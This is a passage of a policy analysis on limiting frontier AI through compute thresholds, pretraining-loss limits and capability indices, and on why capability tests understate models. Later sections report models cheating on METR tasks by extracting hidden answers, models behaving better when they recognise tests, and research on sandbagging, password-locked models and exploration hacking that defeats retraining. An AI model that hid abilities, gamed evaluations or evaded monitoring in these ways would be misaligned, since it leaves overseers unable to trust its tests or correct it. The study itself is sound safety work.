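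Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", is harder to deal with. The student can acquire much of the teacher's capability with far less compute than the teacher needed. If the teacher is never released, outsiders see only a surprisingly good small model. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because the compute of the final training run does not account for these models' performance. Vladimir_Nesov suspects that Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the base model of Mythos 5, but Anthropic has not confirmed it.

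Comparing Chinese and American developers gives a rough idea of how much access to stronger models helps. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American developers closely. The difference includes copied ideas, data and efficiency gains as well as distillation, so the contribution from distillation alone must be less than seven months. But a company distilling its own unreleased model has advantages over a foreign competitor, because it can see the teacher's full reasoning and internal probabilities and faces no access restrictions.

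A compute threshold on single training runs also leaves out experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) reports that leading companies spend a lot of compute testing training recipes before they commit to an expensive run. The article contrasts this with Grok 4. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better than smaller rivals. The threshold would apply to that large run, but not to the thousands of small runs from which a competitor learned to do better.

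Finally, no existing threshold counts the compute a model uses after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the main regimes and found that all of them start from training compute and none attaches a duty to inference. A finished model needs only the forward step, about 2N operations per token. The imaginary model with 200 billion active parameters would use 4×10^20 FLOP to write a billion tokens of reasoning about a single problem. Even an attempt that long takes less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the model, so counting it toward the threshold would barely change the total.

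However, the same model would use as much compute for inference as it did for training after writing about 120 trillion tokens. A company that runs huge numbers of copies for AI research could reach that level, so a separate limit on total inference might be workable for large internal deployments. It would not prevent a company from concentrating a modest amount of compute on one dangerous task.

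### The case for compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these objections. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) recommends a two-stage system. Regulators would use compute to choose which models to test, and would restrict a model only if the tests showed it was dangerous. Testing every new model would be expensive, and the article argues that start-ups would suffer most. Revenue or number of users would not work as a first filter, because regulators can often measure them only after a model is released.

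The small number of frontier training runs supports the argument about cost. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that only a few companies can do these runs, and only once or twice a year each. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats every threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what officials can measure. Officials can measure compute well.

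A compute threshold also helps with latent capability because it doesn't require regulators to know in advance what a model might do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot address failures nobody has thought of. A threshold can alert regulators to an unreleased model even if its developer doesn't yet know its most dangerous ability, provided that the law applies from the start of training and not only at release.

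The argument for a compute filter was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because the most capable models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute. This may still be true of the very strongest models, if Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable. But a filter at 10^26 misses models that advanced the frontier in 2026. Missing a model is worse than testing one unnecessarily, because a missed model never reaches the second stage.

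*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the existing regimes rely on figures the companies report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. The 2024 article called it very unlikely that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then brazenly lie to the government about it. That seems reasonable for a large, established company in a country with strong courts, but it is less reassuring for rival governments, or for a future in which a similar model costs a tenth as much.

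### Which repairs reach unreleased models

The obvious fix is to lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. The European Commission can already update the AI Act's threshold without a full vote of Parliament. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days, but keeping the change longer would require both the United States and China to agree. Anthropic proposes that a government agency review its criteria at least once a year.

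At the sixfold rate, the threshold would have to fall by a factor of six at each annual review to keep matching the same level of capability. Starting from 10^25, it would reach 10^22 in just under four years. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can do a training run of that size in around a week. Thousands of small companies and universities would then come under rules meant for a handful of developers.

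Regulators would also need to know how fast efficiency is improving, and companies have good reasons to withhold the details. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment, arguing that describing exactly what drives the speedup could help others go faster. If a regulator has to infer efficiency from public models instead, its threshold will be out of date by at least the number of months that public models trail internal ones.

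Cumulative counting is better suited to distillation. The rule would add up all the compute that went into a model, including pretraining, later training, generating training data and the compute of any teacher. Suppose an unreleased teacher took 3×10^26 FLOP and its student took 2×10^25. The student alone is well below 10^26, but the cumulative figure is 3.2×10^26. The European Commission already uses a similar calculation in its guidelines to decide whether a distilled model counts as general-purpose. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the calculation includes the compute of both the original model and the distillation.

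A cumulative rule, which counts a teacher model's training compute toward the total for any model trained on its outputs, can reveal an unreleased teacher when its student is released, since an honest developer would have to report the teacher to explain the total. The rule misses a teacher that the company uses only for internal research. It also leaves out the compute used for experiments unless regulators divide it among all the models that benefited, and any method of dividing it would be arbitrary.

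Some draft treaties limit the speed of computation as well as the total. One proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* would cap a cluster at 10^20 FLOP per second, and another would cap it at 10^19. At full speed, the faster cluster would need about 116 days to do 10^27 operations, and the slower one would need more than three years. A speed limit applies to experiments, reinforcement learning and inference, and it lengthens the breakout time of a party that decides to cheat. But it doesn't make existing models less capable, and running a stored model may take only a small part of a permitted cluster.

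The MIRI draft has the same difficulty with existing models. It would ban large amounts of further training on them but let people keep using them. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that an agreement should come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

Thresholds applied to developers can cover models that a compute threshold on each model would miss. Under Anthropic's proposal, a company comes under the rules if it trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering all the models it offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. An independent evaluator would get access to its most capable models. These duties could cover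 the company's strongest unreleased system even if it was a distilled model that took very little compute to train, because the company would qualify through its size and its other models.

This makes a developer threshold the best of these fixes for unreleased capability, though it depends on the company declaring the model. It would also exempt a start-up that spends $900 million a year and has little revenue, however much compute it used, and a large company whose models all stayed below 10^25. Such companies could become more dangerous as efficiency improves. In its framework, Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities over time.

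## Limits on pretraining loss and capability scores

A limit on pretraining loss avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. If a developer finds a way to train the same base model with a tenth of the compute, its compute count no longer reflects how good the model is, but the loss still does. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, considers loss a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. A limit on a capability index would also cover what a developer adds after pretraining. OpenAI's Pachocki favours limits that rely on loss, while Anthropic's Kaplan wants to give more weight to an index. The data they published in late 2026 show how each measure can be misleading.

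### Pachocki's proposal

In his November 2026 post for OpenAI, Pachocki proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each limit would hold until developers met a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, after which they could move on to the next. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another AI system reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki also wants developers to agree on how to test such models by the time anyone, including staff, first uses them. The post doesn't give a number for the first limit or name anyone to judge whether a company has crossed it.

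Perplexity undoes the logarithm in the formula for loss, which puts the same result on a more intuitive scale:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. The table applies this formula to Pachocki's figures, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. OpenAI's test text is code from its own codebase that it kept out of training.

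| Model | Loss (log-perplexity) | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but he expects it to be transformative |

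These differences look small for such large changes in ability. One likely reason is that most tokens in a program are easy to guess, and loss is an average over all of them. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult inference, and a better model gives those tokens a probability of 50% instead of 1%. That improvement lowers the average loss by only ln(50)/1000, or about 0.004.

Pachocki's proposal addresses latent capability because a developer can measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, before it has elicited the model's abilities, written tests for them or decided whether to release the model. Tests also become less informative as models improve. Pachocki notes that GPT-4 had largely saturated the benchmarks people used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, scoring close to the maximum. He also expects models with lower loss to be better at recognising when someone is testing them, which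 would make behavioural tests less trustworthy just as new abilities appear.

He lists several problems himself. Different developers measure loss on different text, loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it omits gains from outside pretraining. Loss also has a floor, because no model could predict all text perfectly, and nobody knows where that floor is.

Successive limits are hard to space because the floor is unknown. If the floor were 0.60, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.88 would remove about 10% of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.67 would remove 30%. If developers spaced their limits evenly, each step would probably allow a larger jump in ability than the one before.

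### How fast loss is falling

METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a trend to the 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, leaving out the unreleased one, and found a sharp bend in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The exact multiple is uncertain because there are few points after the bend. 机器之心 reports METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

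OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732. At the recent rate, the company would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later, in early February 2027, and 0.68 after about four months. At the old rate, even 0.70 would take about a year and a half. Developers who want a limit above Pachocki's window may therefore have only weeks to agree on one.

How long the fast rate will last depends on what caused it. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation and faults METR for leaving it out. In gw's account, OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026 it finished a model known as Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company then had spare compute and several unused improvements to apply in quick succession. gw isn't certain of this but treats it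 as the default explanation.

OpenAI's Pachocki gives a similar account in a footnote, attributing the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. If that is right, part of the fall is a one-off catch-up and the rate may slow again. But he adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models, and he thinks a rapid series of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027.

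The bend could also be partly a measurement error. According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the chart is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. thezvi doubts that measurement error explains the bend. That explanation would be surprising, given how much OpenAI's models improved in 2026.

### Where loss and capability scores disagree

Kaplan agrees that developers must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight, and calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool. His main objection to using it as a limit is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing the loss. As evidence, he cites OpenAI models that Anthropic scored on AECI, its capability index; IT之家 reports the figures. The models are old, dating from 2024 and early 2025, but that is when developers began to use reinforcement learning on a large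 scale.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. An agreement not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model.

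The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2026, when Anthropic's internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points less. A loss limit of 0.240 would have stopped the weaker model. The score gap could be noise, so this is much weaker evidence than the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. This is a serious problem for a limit, which is meant to guarantee that a model is *not* too capable. A high loss can't guarantee that if reinforcement learning can add 22 points to the same kind of base model.

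However, the comparison also shows that capability scores can miss what further training would get out of a model. If o3's abilities came mostly from eliciting what its base model had already learned, then GPT-4o's score of 127 seriously understated what a developer could do with a base model of that quality. An index limit of 130 in 2024 would have allowed GPT-4o, and the developer would have had most of what it needed for o3. Likewise, GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so its score of 137 is a poor guide to what it might have become with o3's training. Pachocki's loss limit is supposed to cover that potential, but nobody knows how much further training can get out of a given base model, so the limit restricts the potential without showing how large it is.

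Progress on the two measures has also sped up at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. OpenAI's loss was barely falling then. In 2026 loss fell much faster, but according to 机器之心, METR did not see a matching acceleration in the index. An agreement that used only loss would have missed the first speedup, and one that used only the index might have detected the second late.

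Rules about the scale of pretraining have had a similar problem. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws around the world assumed larger pretraining runs were the route to better AI, just as companies were turning to other methods such as reasoning. The warning was right about 2025, but a year later pretraining was improving quickly again, so a rule that had dropped it in favour of later training would also have become outdated.

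### How a capability index works

An index such as AECI combines many benchmarks by using item response theory, a statistical method that also underlies many school examinations. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that it places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In a standard version, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

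where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer program looks for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known results at once. The model's C, after conversion to a convenient range, is its place on the index.

This makes it possible to compare models with no benchmarks in common. If a 2024 model was tested only on easy benchmarks and a 2026 model only on hard ones, results from other models tested on some of each can link their scores. Anthropic combines public benchmarks with internal ones, so an outsider can't reproduce its scores from published results alone.

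Capability tests are run on the finished model, so the score includes any gains from reinforcement learning. It also depends on how well the testers elicit the model's abilities. Anthropic scored GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 179.4, but only Claude was tested in its best internal configuration. The figures therefore don't show how much of the three-point difference comes from the models. An agreement with a limit of 178 would need to state which configuration counts.

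Saturation makes scores less precise at the top. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 would score 27% and one with 150 would score 50%, a difference that testers can easily detect. Models with capabilities of 186 and 196 are also 10 points apart, but they would score 97% and 99%, and a few badly written questions could hide that difference. Only harder benchmarks would fix this, and someone has to write them before the models arrive.

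Epoch AI estimated the capability score of Gemini 3 Pro, a leading Google model from November 2025, at 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval spans nearly seven points, about the same as the gap between Anthropic's best internal and public models in November 2026. Anthropic may measure its own models more precisely, since it can run as many benchmarks as it likes. Still, an inspector with a margin of error similar to Epoch's could not say confidently whether a model was a few points over a limit.

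Measures that don't combine many benchmarks have the same problem. METR estimates how long a programming task a model can complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence for the upper bound that a limit requires.

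### Ways around a loss limit

Developers have always tried to lower their loss, but a limit would give them a reason to raise it, or at least to report a higher number, while keeping the model just as useful. Kaplan thinks they would lose little by doing this, because neither customers nor employees care about the loss itself. 机器之心 lists some of the methods he mentions. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model's weights towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could change that schedule and recover the lost quality later. It could also include ordinary next-token prediction in its reinforcement learning stage, so that much of the pretraining would happen after the official measurement.

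Other methods change what the model learns to predict. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, published an analysis of Pachocki's proposal in December 2026. In it, Larsen and colleagues mention training a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words in the middle of a text. A model that learned only to fill in missing words might be very capable but still predict the next token badly. A company could also train a model on data that worsens the model's loss in a way auditors would struggle to undo.

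Companies might adopt any of these methods for good technical reasons, which makes cheating hard to define. Larsen and colleagues still expect people to notice egregious cases and tighten the standard over time.

Kaplan argues that an index is harder to manipulate, because a company would have to make its product worse or lie about the results. This argument is convincing for a model on sale but much weaker for an unreleased one, since there are no customers to lose. A company could give auditors a version with poor tools and little computing time while its staff used a better one. Lying would still be risky, but choosing a mediocre test setup might not count as lying.

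Comparing losses between companies is an easier problem to solve. Loss is an average per token, and each company uses a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a million bytes of text equally well, each with a total loss of 200,000. If one tokenizer cuts the text into 250,000 tokens, the loss per token is 0.80. If the other cuts it into 200,000 longer tokens, the loss per token is 1.00. The second model would look much worse only because its tokens are longer.

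Dividing by bytes instead of tokens fixes this:

bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Both models then score 0.29. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested this measure when Microsoft published the loss of its MAI-2 Base model. According to thezvi, Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's only because it had access to OpenAI's test set and used the same tokenizer. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi relays a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce longer tokens, so an uncorrected chart would understate the improvement.

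Pretraining loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Pachocki warns that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor measure of them, because of what OpenAI trained them on. A modern company could exploit this by leaving one kind of code out of pretraining and teaching it later. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily make a shared dataset for all frontier companies. It would have to stay secret and cover many kinds of text, or companies could arrange for their models to do badly on it.

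### What the two sides would do instead

Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They conclude that it would be good, but worse than other ways of pacing AI. They are not very concerned about the unknown floor or the lack of a link to practical tasks, because those problems affect the decision of when to slow down, and they think the time is now. They worry more about what companies can do with their existing base models. They find it plausible that further training alone could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the limit.

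They therefore want a loss limit to be one part of a larger agreement, with an independent party to judge compliance. They would mainly add a limit on research into better pretraining methods, so that companies don't save up improvements to use when the loss limit ends. A lasting slowdown would eventually need to restrict training after pretraining too. They accept that an incomplete standard could distract people from a better one, but think people are more likely to build on it.

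Kaplan worries instead that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller base models with very heavy reinforcement learning. A badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing what its developers intended, and Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments where this could happen. As evidence that larger base models are safer, Kaplan compares four recent Claude models on an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. IT之家 reports scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, in order of increasing model size.

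Four models are too few to establish much. The bigger problem, which Kaplan concedes, is that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, so its better score may partly reflect good behaviour under observation. He also admits that stronger base models can reason more without writing it down, which is the risk that concerns Pachocki. Kaplan hopes that the AI systems monitoring these models will improve at the same rate.

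Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Assessors inside the companies would check the results on unreleased models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly thinks that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as performance. This combination is harder to game than any single number, but it is also harder to turn into a limit, because the parties must decide what happens when the measurements conflict, as they did for GPT-4.5 and o3.

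### Checking either number on an unreleased model

To check a pretraining loss, an outsider would need the base model as it was at the end of pretraining, because later training changes the weights and therefore the loss. The company would have to keep that version and let the outsider obtain the probability the model gives to every token of the test text, which an ordinary chat interface doesn't provide. The outsider would also need test text that the company hadn't seen.

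The measurement takes little compute. Running a model with 200 billion active parameters over 10 million tokens takes about 4×10^18 operations, or roughly three hours on one H100 chip at 40% efficiency. Checking for manipulation takes much more work. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to read the pretraining code and examine the data, in addition to any training they do to recover hidden abilities. Auditors would also need the records of any later training, to check that the company hadn't continued pretraining under another name.

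To check an index score, testers need the finished model and the best tools, prompts and settings that the company's staff use with it. They need enough computing time to match serious internal use, and a version of the model without the safeguards that make public models refuse some tasks. They also need difficult, unpublished benchmarks, and each benchmark's values of D and a to convert test results into an index score. If the index includes the company's internal benchmarks, the testers need those too.

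To check a limit on either pretraining loss or capability scores, inspectors would need evidence that the model they examine is the one the company reported, and that the company has no stronger model. The public has no such evidence for Anthropic's best internal model of November 2026, only the loss and index score that Anthropic published.

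## Why a test can understate what a model can do

A capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, even when nobody doubts that the company has given inspectors its strongest model. Solving a problem shows that the model has the ability, but a failure could mean either that it lacks the ability or that the testers didn't bring it out.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the capabilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. Asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability. One successful prompt shows that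 a model possesses a capability, but a tester would have to rule out every reasonable prompt to show that it doesn't.

This definition is too narrow for an agreement between developers. It excludes abilities that a little fine-tuning would bring out, and a company that holds the weights can fine-tune its model at any time.

### Prompts, tools and compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put the improvements from better prompts and tools on a common scale, which they call compute-equivalent gain:

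compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score.

Suppose a developer connects a model trained with 4×10^25 FLOP to better tools, and its score on a programming test rises as much as it would have with five times the training compute. On that test, the model now performs like one trained with 2×10^26 FLOP, but a rule with a threshold of 10^26 would not apply to it. Even if the developer spent 1% of the original compute teaching the model to use the tools, the total would rise only to 4.04×10^25. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues used to study training efficiency, a fivefold gain is worth 0.168 × ln 5, or about 0.27, which better training methods took about eleven months to add.

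Fivefold was a modest gain by the standards of 2023. These are some of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed then:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
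| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times higher |
| An agent that gives subtasks to copies of itself | More than 10 on one programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on one mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

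Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results rather than running experiments, and they had little confidence in any single figure. They also did not know how much several techniques would add when combined, so multiplying the figures would be a mistake. The gains are often narrow. For example, a model that learns to use a calculator improves at arithmetic but not at translation.

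The figures don't carry over to current models either. Developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools, so an ordinary test in 2026 already includes much of what testers had to add in 2023. But differences in training after pretraining still matter. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that benchmark scores vary substantially even among models with similar pretraining compute.

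Companies give few details about how they allow for future improvements of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework a score of 25% on this point. It called for more detail about reasoning models in particular, because extra computing time can often make them more capable.

### Too little computing time

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) offers a rule of thumb for converting computing time into training compute:

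effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference compute

Ten times as much inference would therefore be equivalent to about five times (10^0.7) as much training compute, the same gain as in the example above. The paper warns against relying too much on such formulas because the benefit depends on the task.

Experiments at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, show how much the gain from a larger token budget varies between tasks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with much larger token budgets than usual. The models could summarise their earlier work when they ran short of space and submit answers repeatedly. The table gives the average gain over the usual budget for the five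 benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Where the usual budget is a range, the gain is measured from the top of that range.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget in tokens | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
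| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely across models, so testers can't correct a low-budget test by adding 12 points to every score. As budgets grew on FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while newer ones generally kept improving. A test that keeps the same budget for years may therefore understate the capability of each new generation by more than the last.

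In cybersecurity, all ten models that AISI tested on 71 hacking challenges were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so even the larger budgets were too small to show everything the models could do. In March 2026 AISI reported that recent models, since about November 2025, could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget in such tests. By the rule of thumb, that would be equivalent to five to fifteen times as much training compute, though nobody has checked the rule on these tests.

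Longer tasks need far more tokens. The Decoder reports AISI's finding that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert one minute, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task. If a test stops every attempt at 50 million tokens, no model can be expected to finish a one-week task, however capable it is.

A larger budget can also inflate a score. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of a model's submissions was correct, and counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. Their scoring suits hacking, because an attacker can see which attempt worked, but it would be misleading for medical advice, where a patient may not be able to tell which answer is correct.

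### Tests that are too easy

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, meaning that it would complete tasks of that length half the time. To estimate a model's horizon, METR runs the model six times on every task in its collection, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. METR can locate that point well only if the collection has plenty of tasks that the model completes only some of the time.

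In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 took a human eight hours or more. Within months, Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper end of the range these tasks cover. METR put the time horizon of an early version at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to The Decoder, METR thinks its tasks could still identify a model much more capable than the best public ones, but could not support precise comparisons in this range.

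Mythos Preview's true horizon could be as short as 8.5 hours or as long as 55. Under an agreement with a 24-hour limit, it would pass if inspectors had to prove a violation, but fail if the company had to prove compliance.

Harder tasks would help, but they are slow to make. METR usually pays skilled professionals to attempt each task to measure how long it takes. Thirty new 160-hour tasks, each attempted by three people, would take 14,400 hours, or about seven years of one person's work. Many people could share the work, but each task would still take a month, and frontier models were improving noticeably from month to month in 2026.

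METR had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
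| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Its standard method counts cheating as failure, which is sensible if the aim is to find out whether the model can do the work. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it properly, so the lowest figure may be too low. METR's more useful conclusion, drawn from other benchmarks and the long-term trend, was that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art.

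### Models trained to hide an ability

To check whether a test can find a hidden ability, researchers need a model that they know has one. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models in 2024 by "password-locking" them. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the full ability without the password.

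On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem often improved performance on others too. Even without good examples, reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability in many cases, as long as the researchers could recognise a good answer and had passable ones to start from. The models were small by today's standards, and nobody had designed them to resist retraining.

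AISI set a harder test, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team of researchers prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test unless a secret trigger was present. The other three performed normally, though two had odd habits, such as switching languages partway through their reasoning. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests. It had 160 person-hours to investigate without training the models, then 80 more in which it could train them.

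In the first phase, the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. They accused all three normal models of sandbagging and named one of the two sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy. After the second phase, they had two right. They caught the sandbagger they had missed and cleared one normal model, but withdrew their correct accusation against the other sandbagger. Random guessing would have given two or three correct answers on average.

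The score understates how well the individual methods worked, partly because the auditors ran out of time to use the best one on every model.

| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| Reading the models' answers | Missed a sandbagger and cast suspicion on normal models |
| Prompting the models to do better | Unreliable |
| Probes that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity | Better, but gave false alarms and was hard to trust |
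| Adding random noise inside the model | Promising, but tried only after the answers were known |
| Training the models not to refuse requests | Ineffective |
| Training on examples from a different test | Ineffective |
| Training on one correct example from the same test | Restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but sometimes raised normal models' scores too |

The false alarms in the last row would be a serious problem in a trial for cheating, but a smaller one in enforcing a capability limit. If one example is enough to raise a normal model's score, the developer can get the higher performance with almost no effort, so that performance should count toward the limit. Inspectors can use the higher score without deciding whether anyone meant to hide it. Intent would matter only if the agreement punished deliberate concealment more severely than an honest underestimate.

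A worse problem is that training on one kind of task doesn't always carry over to another. It did in 2024, but not in 2025, when one team was trying to defeat the other. Inspectors may therefore need an example of the skill they are looking for. They can get one for a known danger such as hacking, but not for an ability that nobody has thought of.

Taylor and colleagues are cautious about how far their results apply. They can't estimate how often a method would succeed because they had only ten models, including five easier ones in a trial round, and one auditing team. Both sandbaggers in the main exercise came from the same base model, and deliberately locked models may be easier to restore than a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

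### Newer evidence on recovery and detection

Work in 2026 has made reinforcement learning look less dependable for recovering suppressed skills. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built reasoning models that deliberately underperformed on certain biology or AI research tasks while doing well on related ones. Reinforcement learning failed to restore the suppressed skill, but fine-tuning on ordinary worked examples restored it quickly. This makes sense because reinforcement learning has little to reinforce if a model never succeeds, while worked examples supply successes to learn from.

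Worked examples have to come from someone who can do the task. Greenblatt and colleagues warned in 2024 that fine-tuning may be unreliable once a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the examples. AI models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If such a model hid part of its mathematical ability, inspectors might have no suitable examples and have to fall back on the method that failed in 2026. Outputs from another model could help, but only if inspectors had a strong enough one.

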